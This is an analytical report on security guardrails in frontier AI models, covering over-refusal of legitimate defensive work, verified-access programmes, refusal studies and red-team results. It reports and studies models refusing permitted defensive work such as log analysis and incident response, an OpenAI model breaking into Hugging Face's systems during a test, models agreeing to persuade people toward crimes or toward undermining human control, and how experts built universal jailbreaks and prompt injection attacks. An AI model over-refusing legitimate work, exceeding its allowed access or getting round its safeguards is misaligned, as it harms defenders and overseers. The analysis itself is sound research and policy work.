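Classifiers make mistakes, but their error rate can fall. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 60 per cent fewer security blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company says the guardrails are equally robust. If both of Anthropic's claims are right, many of the earlier blocks were avoidable, and better classifiers can partly replace a wide safety margin.

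The width of the margin also reflects a commercial choice about when to release the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* quotes Anthropic as saying that it tuned the guardrails conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". A later release might have had more precise classifiers that blocked fewer harmless requests, but users would have had to wait for the model's other capabilities.

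#### What a missed request costs

Misuse of the most advanced capabilities could cause very great harm. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber, its security model, helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. A criminal group with unrestricted use of such a model could do enormous damage before anyone repaired the flaws.

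Answering a security question does much less additional harm when an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its guardrails, Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. It found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the results still weaken the case for blocking such requests.

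If nine out of ten attackers whom Fable 5 refuses could get an equally useful answer from another model, M falls to a tenth of its former value, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. The provider should then answer many requests that it previously had reason to block.

#### What a blocked request costs

Anthropic has described the effect of wrongly blocked requests on users mainly as frustration. For a defender the harm can be greater, because a blocked request may leave a flaw in place for an attacker to find. Blocking a legitimate request can then lead to some of the same harm as allowing a malicious one, which makes the difference in harm between the two errors smaller.

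Falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces this problem for easy tasks, since that model was among those that could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon case. The problem remains for flaws that are hard to find, where a defender most needs the stronger model.

In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argues that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organisations have it. He was welcoming Fable 5's general release, but the same reasoning counts against withholding the model's strongest security abilities from most defenders. Andrew Rubin, chief executive of the security company Illumio, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers will go after the underlying capability rather than work through a restricted interface. If he is right, the restrictions mostly inconvenience defenders.

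Rubin's objection is more convincing for well-funded groups than for casual attackers, who are more likely to use whatever is easily available. Neither he nor Boehm offered data on how attackers choose their tools, and both work for companies that sell security products. Anthropic expects other models to catch up, and IDM reported it as saying that cheap, fast models with powerful security capabilities were "around the corner". A margin around the strongest capabilities can therefore delay attackers, but the delay is useful only if defenders can use those capabilities to find and repair flaws in the meantime.

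These points support blocking a wide margin of requests around capabilities that few other models have. The case is much weaker for low-risk vulnerability searches, which Anthropic defines as those other models or tools can already do. Blocking these searches does little to keep information from attackers, so the main justification is that it makes jailbreaks harder and reduces the chance of missing a more harmful request.

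### Verified access

Verification gives the provider some of the information that the text of a request lacks. A request for an exploit is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a penetration-testing firm with verified credentials than from an anonymous account. In the formula, p is lower, so the provider can answer without changing its view of the costs. The boundary is stricter for higher-risk accounts because p is higher for them.

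Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced a single level of access with three in October 2026. It covers Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable. OpenAI's programme is Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported in August 2026 that the programme had two levels, Blue and Red. The table shows both programmes as they stood in November.

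| Level | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming whether suspected flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
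| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on Astra, specialised security models, penetration testing and exploit development |

The checks become stricter at higher levels. An individual applying to Anthropic for Defense Access needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs a recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has existed for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, although high demand has made Red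 Team decisions take longer. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

Anthropic keeps some prohibitions at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. The list does not include writing malware or evading antivirus software, both of which Fable 5 blocks for everyone. Approved red teams may therefore be able to do some of this, although the Usage Policy still applies in full.

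OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. Approval loosens the guardrails only after the user or an administrator switches Daybreak on, and only for some models. In September, OpenAI said that Blue customers would get access to Astra's advanced security capabilities after an initial group of testers. In November, it still listed Astra and both GPT-6.2 models with standard guardrails for Blue customers, and said it was working on giving them Astra's looser setting, which was used for some of Astra's published security results.

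The newest specialised model is more restricted still. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits the researcher sets. Only selected Red customers received it at first. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI planned to give all Red customers access over the following weeks, and gave them the older GPT-5.6 Cyber immediately.

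#### Who is left out

Self-employed penetration testers need Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red for their work. Individuals cannot apply for either, though OpenAI says a few have access as exceptions. A one-person company cannot meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers, so it would need one of the other credentials. An independent bug hunter can get Defense Access and confirm that a flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires the level above.

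Providers also restrict how security companies use their models to serve customers. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use the model and give customers finished reports. It has begun to accept some defensive products, provided customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work and directs companies with outside customers to a separate partner programme.

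An organisation can also be refused access for reasons unrelated to its competence. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. A hospital's security team could therefore have more difficulty getting access because of the country it works in, even though its systems need the same protection as any other hospital's. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

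Both companies subsidise some defenders, though applicants still have to qualify. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

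These decisions affect competition as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry. A testing firm that fails verification may lose clients to one that passes. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

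Verification can establish who holds an account and what they do for a living, but not whether a system's owner has agreed to a particular test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it still relies on the applicant's word. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A criminal could also steal an approved account, so the guardrail also depends on login security. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even Defense Access customers to use login methods that resist phishing, and will stop accepting long-lived API keys from them.

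## How often legitimate security work is refused

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve penetration testing and exploit development for verified customers, so their systems follow policy when they refuse this work to anyone else. A refusal to analyse logs or tighten a server's settings is an over-refusal, because the companies mean to allow both. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) describe *Defensive Refusal Bias* as the first systematic study of how language models refuse legitimate defenders. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

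### The student competition study

The researchers collected 2,390 pairs of requests and responses from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Because the contest was authorised, the study treats every refusal as a mistake.

A program searched each response for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm unable to". The study counted flat refusals, deflections (such as advice to consult a professional) and vague answers as refusals. Further word searches sorted the requests by task and marked those that contained any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload". They also marked those in which the user claimed authorisation, for example by mentioning the "blue team", the usual name for defenders.

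| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
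| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, without reasoning about the user's intent or authority. They offer two possible reasons why claiming authorisation seems to make refusal more likely. The claim may mark the request as sensitive, or the model may have learned that people attempting jailbreaks often pretend to be authorised.

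The figures for the three models do not come from a controlled comparison. The study counts 291 refusals in 2,390 exchanges across all three models, which implies that each exchange involved only one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have refused more often partly because it received different requests.

#### Attack vocabulary

The paper describes the requests without attack vocabulary as "semantically equivalent" to those with it, but its main comparison is between different requests, grouped by the words they contained. A student who writes "exploit" may well be asking for something closer to an attack than a student who doesn't, so the gap between refusal rates of 30.5 and 11.2 per cent does not show that the word itself caused the refusals.

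The published rates also imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the 11 words. The models refused about 36 of those and about 255 of the other 2,270, so nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests that contained none of the words.

The researchers also tested how well different features of a request predict a refusal, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1.

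Attack words and claims of authorisation together had an AUC of only 0.572. This is low mainly because so few requests contained them. For a single yes-or-no feature, the AUC is:

AUC = 0.5 + (share of refused requests with the feature − share of answered requests with it) ÷ 2

About 12 per cent of the refused requests and 4 per cent of the answered ones contained an attack word, so using these words to predict refusal gives an AUC of about 0.54. A word could have a large effect on the few requests that contain it and still explain very few refusals overall.

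Sentence embeddings predicted refusals much better, with an AUC of 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Refused requests also formed clusters. On average, 32.7 per cent of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request were also refused, compared with 12.3 per cent of the ten closest to an answered request.

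These results are good evidence that refusals depend more on the subject of the whole request than on particular words. They are weaker evidence that the models ignore intent, because requests for attack tools resemble each other, and a careful human reviewer who refused only those requests would produce a similar pattern.

#### Claims of authorisation

The study has somewhat better evidence on authorisation, because the researchers had a language model remove the claims of authorisation from requests while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. The published rates suggest that this involved about 130 requests, so roughly ten fewer were refused. A model's output varies between attempts, so some refused requests would have been answered if the researchers had simply sent them again, and the paper reports no control for this.

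The paper's worked example is also a weak test. A student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for use in a "cybersecurity competition try-out". Llama refused, but answered a version that said "cybersecurity challenge" instead. Both versions mention a contest, so the rewording hardly removed the claim of authorisation. The study's highest refusal rate, 50.0 per cent for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, appears to come from only about ten requests.

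The example also casts doubt on the assumption that every request was defensive. A program that guesses passwords is an attack tool, even when a teacher uses it for training. Anthropic put credential attacks in its high-risk class in July 2026, so Claude Fable 5 would be following that policy if it blocked this request. An unknown number of the study's 291 refusals may be similar cases.

Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, since real security teams have explicit permissions that others can check. A claim of authorisation typed into a prompt cannot be checked in the same way. In its assessment of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. From a provider's point of view, a model should give these claims little weight,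 but they should not make it more likely to refuse a harmless request.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose setting stated intent aside. They would judge a request by its technical content on five dimensions:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
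- how technically complex the work is
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for it

Under this approach, a model would analyse a log whether or not the user claimed authorisation, since defenders ask for this constantly and it contributes little to an attack. The approach would not help an authorised penetration tester get an exploit, because an attacker's request would have the same content.

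#### Errors in counting refusals

The program that counted refusals also searched for warnings, including the phrases "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", and a single match was enough to count an answer as a refusal. A complete answer on how to secure a server would count if it advised turning off a service that "could be used for" an attack, as would an answer that correctly called a file "potentially malicious". Such phrases are natural in answers about system hardening and malware analysis, the two tasks with the highest refusal rates, so those rates (43.8 and 34.3 per cent) are among the least reliable figures in the study.

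Three of the researchers checked the program by labelling 200 responses. The program classed 50 per cent as refusals, while the researchers, by majority vote, classed 35 per cent as refusals. The two methods agreed on 80 per cent of responses. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 responses the program flagged were not refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues say that their rates are therefore upper bounds, but this does not follow for the overall figure. The program passed far more responses than it flagged, so even a small share of missed refusals adds up. If the error rates in the check applied to the whole set:

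true refusals ≈ 0.65 × 291 + 0.05 × 2,099 ≈ 294

That is almost the same as the 291 reported. The estimate is rough, since it depends on only five missed refusals in the sample. It suggests that the overall rate of 12.2 per cent may be about right, even though many individual labels are wrong. These errors could still distort comparisons between tasks, because the false alarms are probably concentrated in some tasks.

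The study supports only the conclusion that 2024 models refused or deflected roughly one in eight requests in a defensive contest. These refusals presumably came from the models' training, since Anthropic says that even Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, had no guardrail that blocked security requests in real time. Claude Fable 5, the subject of the complaints, is much newer and has separate classifiers, so the 2024 rates cannot show how often it refuses.

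### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that sent flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that during his first tests the system rerouted routine work in incident response, detection and basic forensics (examining a computer for traces of an attack). CSO suggested that the classifiers might be reacting to security as a subject, not only to dangerous requests.

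Lee's account describes one expert's early experience and gives no counts. But the list Anthropic published a few weeks later includes incident response, log analysis and threat hunting among the benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. If Lee's tasks were as routine as he said, most of the blocks he described were over-refusals by Anthropic's standard.

Other testers had similar problems. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that fallback rates varied between tests and reached 100 per cent on ProgramBench. The guardrails also intervened in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, though both have little to do with security. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that Fable 5 scored zero on the affected tasks, but does not say how many there were or which classifier intervened.

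Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's guardrails triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure covers all users and all classifiers, including those for biology, chemistry and distillation (training a competing model on another model's output). If 3 per cent of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average would still be below 5 per cent. The figure is therefore consistent with Lee's experience, and a security team can learn little from it about how often its own work would be interrupted.

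Counting sessions also gives the same weight to a session in which one request out of 300 goes to Opus 4.8 as to one in which nearly all of them do. A security team would need to know what share of its permitted requests the classifiers block, and Anthropic's launch figure does not provide this.

Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the guardrails, which had a deliberately wide safety margin, were "stricter than would be ideal". The problem probably worsened in July, when Fable 5 returned from suspension with an additional classifier that Anthropic said flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

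### Narrowing the classifiers

The clearest reduction in over-refusal came in biology. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier with a version that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests.

Anthropic rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail. After biology experts and others commented on the changes, the company created new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

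The update helped patients, students and doctors far more than research biologists. Fable 5 still sent requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could look much like a request for help making a poison.

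In August, Anthropic used the 85 per cent figure for the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description would not include fallbacks on research requests, so the total reduction could be smaller than 85 per cent if research makes up much of the traffic.

Neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses. A classifier could achieve the same reduction by becoming more accurate or by blocking less. Anthropic's account of the retraining makes greater accuracy plausible, especially since the old classifier blocked nearly the whole subject. But outsiders cannot tell from the 85 per cent figure alone how much the change weakened protection.

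#### The change for security work

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, brought a similar change for security. The company told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the security guardrails. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change. Anthropic had aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding source-code vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, but it allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for any vulnerability.

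*Made with Fable 5.1* also describes the change as 60 per cent fewer false positives. That is a different quantity, because Anthropic meant to block some of the searches that the old policy blocked. The company does not separate the effect of the new policy from that of better classifiers.

Fable 5.1 still redirects penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which are in the form a computer runs and don't include the source code. Anthropic blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs because attackers use them more often than defenders do. The restriction also affects companies that want to check software they have bought, since customers often receive only the compiled version.

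According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's guardrails are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, cut security interventions by about a further 60 per cent in early testing. If both releases cut interventions by 60 per cent on the same measure, there would be about 16 with Fable 5.2 for every 100 with Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4 × 100). But a security team cannot work out how many interventions remain without knowing how often they occurred with Fable 5.

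Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major source of criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

### OpenAI's claim for GPT-6 Astra

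OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and also handles harmful requests more safely. It calls this a "Pareto improvement", an economics term for a change that makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. Improving both would be valuable because a provider can easily reduce over-refusal by letting a model answer more requests of every kind, including harmful ones.

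The claim rests on OpenAI's chart of safety against helpfulness, where Astra does better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures. OpenAI also reports that Astra adds fewer excessive or judgmental warnings to its answers.

This evidence gives little information about security work in particular. The chart combines requests from many sensitive subjects. OpenAI also wrote the policy, chose the difficult test cases and scored the answers. The helpfulness score covers only legitimate requests, so if the policy counts a professional's request for an exploit to use in an authorised test as prohibited, the default version of Astra could refuse it without affecting the score.

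OpenAI ran these evaluations, like its jailbreak tests, without the filters that surround Astra in its products. Anthropic's results show how much such filters can add to over-refusal. Its system card reports that Mythos 5.1, tested without Fable's additional guardrails, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects and continued to help with benign and dual-use security tasks. Fable 5.1 is the same model, so most of the extra interruptions its users see must come from the classifiers. A customer choosing between Astra and Fable would need a test of the complete products on the same defensive tasks. RefusalBench offers a similar comparison for protein design but has no security tasks.

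### Whether refusals burden defenders more than attackers

Campbell and colleagues argue that guardrails can help attackers by slowing only defenders. An attacker can choose a model without guardrails, while a company's security team usually has to use an approved commercial service. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, makes the same argument and calls the disadvantage to defenders a "safety penalty". It cites GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which have far fewer restrictions than the main Western services. Attackers who want even fewer restrictions can remove the safety training from an existing model.

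The delay caused by a refusal can hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can try again tomorrow or use another model, but a security team responding to an attack may lose control of more machines while an analyst rewords a request or does the work by hand.

Cisco Talos gives an example from July 2026, when, during a test, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Talos, Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused, and switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Talos does not name the model that refused or say how long the delay lasted. If its account is accurate, the model refused to help with the kind of incident response that Anthropic classes as benign. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to switch, since it works with models like GLM-5.2 every day.

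Refusals may be more disruptive when software agents do the work. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused request, whereas an automated agent may fail without anyone noticing. If an agent had to complete five steps, each with an independent 12.2 per cent chance of refusal (the average in their study), it would complete all five only about 52 per cent of the time (0.878⁵). The steps in a real task are related, so the figure could be quite different, but even a low refusal rate can interrupt a large share of long tasks.

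#### The providers' reply

Anthropic argues that the activities it prohibits outright, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and that its most capable models could give criminals help they could not get elsewhere. On this view, the guardrail has worked even if an attacker turns to an unrestricted model, because that model is weaker. Defenders whose requests are blocked still get an answer from an Opus model, and they can apply for verified access.

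Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the restricted models are. Talos says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, guardrails keep little from attackers, and defenders who switch to an open-weight model lose little in quality. The main burden on defenders would be the time and expertise needed to switch. If the restricted models are far ahead, each refusal hurts defenders more, but the guardrails also keep more from attackers. The argument that defenders suffer most is therefore strongest where switching is slow and the refused task would be of little use to an attacker.

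Anthropic's tests of its own models show that the gap between Mythos 5.1 and the weaker Opus 5 depends on the task. In one test, a model had to find a flaw in open-source software and then develop an attack from it. The two models found a flaw at about the same rate (78.7 per cent of trials for Mythos 5.1 and 79.4 per cent for Opus 5), but Mythos 5.1 reached the highest level of attack on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In another test, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, while Opus 5 succeeded in 131. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal protections, and neither test included open-weight models.

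These results support restrictions on building exploits, where the most capable models could give an attacker substantial extra help. They also support Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, since blocking those searches withheld little from attackers. The providers' reply is weakest for log analysis, incident response and system hardening, because refusing that work protects almost no one and the providers do not intend to refuse it.

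Nobody has shown how much these refusals affect the outcome of an attack. The student competition could have provided some evidence, because every team received a score. Campbell and colleagues say they compared each team's refusal rate with its score, but they do not report the result. Talos advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, which would give providers and their critics refusal rates from real defensive work on current models. It also suggests software that sends refused requests to a second model the team controls.

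## How security guardrails hold up under deliberate attack

A guardrail can fail by refusing requests it should allow (over-refusal) or by allowing requests that the provider prohibits. How often the second failure happens depends largely on how hard the user tries to cause it, so a test result means little unless we know who was attacking and for how long.

### Plain requests

Current guardrails stop most prohibited security requests when the user simply asks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the same security tasks under its default guardrails and under the looser ones intended for verified defenders. Some tasks required a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of these under the default guardrails and 92 per cent under the looser ones. For tasks that involved attacking computer systems to test them, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9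 per cent. Because the model was the same, the guardrails must account for nearly all of the difference.

SecureBio, a nonprofit organisation that studies biological risks, compiled biology requests that it thought a model should refuse, and found more gaps. With its guardrails on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests and gave substantive answers to the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 66.2 per cent. With this improvement, the share of benign requests that the system allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 per cent.

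In OpenAI's own biology test, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on the most severe requests. SecureBio's test used different requests and counted refusals, whereas OpenAI treats any response that stays within its policy as safe. SecureBio has also noted that when a model doesn't refuse, its answers vary a lot in risk.

Guardrails can also cover a single subject unevenly. AISI has seen systems refuse some malicious requests but answer others in the same category without a jailbreak.

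### Reworded requests

A user can sometimes get prohibited help by asking for a different kind of writing. Leading models refuse virtually every direct request for help with a serious crime, but many agree when asked to persuade someone else to commit it, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI.

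The test pairs a model with a person who disagrees with a statement, then records whether the model tries to change the person's mind. The topics range from harmless preferences, such as cake over pie, to terrorism recruitment and child sexual abuse. FAR.AI published results for 12 models in August 2025 and for several newer ones in February 2026. The table shows how often models tried to persuade on topics that almost everyone considers harmful.

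| Model | Round | Share of harmful topics on which it tried to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | August 2025 | Nearly 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | August 2025 | 35% |
| Most cautious model in the round | August 2025 | About 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | Almost all |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | February 2026 | Much lower than Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Near zero |
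| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Near zero |

OpenAI and Anthropic had largely closed the gap within six months. Their new models also began to refuse some requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control, but still complied with 80 to 85 per cent of them. Kowal and colleagues take the change as proof that developers can almost eliminate this kind of compliance. The test and its code were public, so developers could have trained against it, and the improvement may be specific to this kind of request.

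Google's result varied with the model's reasoning setting and the wording of the instructions. Gemini 3 Pro has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. At the low setting it tried to persuade on about 90 per cent of the harmful topics, and at the high setting on about 25 per cent, below the 35 per cent recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers removed two sentences of framing from their instructions, the rate fell to 75 per cent. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both reasoning settings.

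Over a year, the rate also rose and fell from one Gemini Pro release to the next with no overall trend, so a customer cannot assume that a new version will refuse what the old one refused.

The test counts attempts at persuasion but does not measure whether they would succeed, which the researchers could not ethically test on such topics. Google's assessment found Gemini 3 Pro more likely to attempt manipulation than earlier models, but no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues reply that it probably was more effective, since the average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled. The error bars on Google's measurements are too wide to give much support to either view.

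These results show that refusal training can cover one form of a harmful request and miss another that the same policy would prohibit. They don't provide a failure rate for computer security because the requests concern persuasion.

### Users who keep trying

Most people whose requests are refused know little about jailbreaks, but they can look up published techniques. AISI found that basic, widely available techniques still work on some recent systems. An expert jailbroke one leading model in ten minutes using a technique that was already public. An ordinary user who had read about it could probably have done the same, though perhaps not as quickly.

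OpenAI reports that in its test with adaptive attacker models, Astra held out better than the company's earlier models did. The attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training, which makes the result more convincing than a test against familiar attacks.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 prompt injection attacks from its public contests to estimate how often repeated attempts succeed. It estimated that attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5 per cent of cases against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates may not apply to jailbreaking, because someone trying to jailbreak a model has more control over the conversation than someone who can only plant text in a document.

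OpenAI says that repeated attempts to chain exploits, or to get practical help with dangerous biology, can lead it to review an account. It may then restrict the account, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or close it. OpenAI worries less about a single failure of its biology safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need detailed help at many steps. But in its security planning it also considers users who split a harmful task into harmless parts and spread them over several sessions or accounts. Reviewing one account at a time would be a weak defence against this.

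### What AISI's red team found

AISI's red team has attacked the guardrails of most leading developers. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The 40-fold increase in effort is between two of these systems, which AISI does not name.

An expert needed ten minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse, using the public technique described above. Doing the same with the second system took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

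This is progress, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. The comparison also partly reflects the difference between applying a known technique and inventing a new one. If a developer fixes the last publicly known weakness, the time an attack takes can immediately jump from minutes to hours, and it can fall just as quickly if someone publishes the new technique.

According to AISI, its jailbreaks reliably produced prohibited information about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no guardrails, even though they took longer to find. AISI also warns that a high compliance rate does not by itself show danger, because the rate does not measure whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

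#### Differences by subject, provider and access

Xander Davies gives further times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work. The times are approximate, and he calls the measure "pretty rough".

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different subjects | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
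| Recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The difference between subjects within one model is about 30-fold, nearly as large as the improvement between the two models. A developer can therefore accurately report strong protection against biological misuse on the same day that users post genuine examples of prohibited answers on other subjects. Davies gives this as one reason outsiders find it so hard to tell how easy jailbreaking is.

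Developers have put more resources into biology safeguards, and some of their classifiers cover only biology. AISI adds that a subject with few benign uses is easier to defend, because the provider can block more of it without turning away legitimate users. Computer security has many benign uses, so a provider that wants equally strong protection there has to refuse more legitimate requests or build a much more precise classifier.

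More capable models have not proved much harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition run with Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Davies and AISI both attribute improvements in resistance to the money and effort that developers put into guardrails. AISI notes that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands messages that a weaker monitor does not.

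#### Models that anyone can download

Guardrails on open-weight models are easy to defeat because the person running the model controls it. Basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the user can leave out any separate classifier. The developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded.

Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported a test of this approach on open-weight models for protein research. The filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others intact, but further training might restore what it had removed.

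Even if commercial models could not be jailbroken, attackers could still turn to open-weight models. In mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the security skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Guardrails on the leading closed models may therefore keep a given security skill from attackers for only about half a year.

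### Repeated tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's 2026 tests of two OpenAI models give the clearest public record of what happens after an expert team gets past a model's guardrails. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 confirms that AISI tested the model's security skills and guardrails before release. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious security request OpenAI had flagged. It also worked during multi-step tasks.

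OpenAI then updated its guardrails several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

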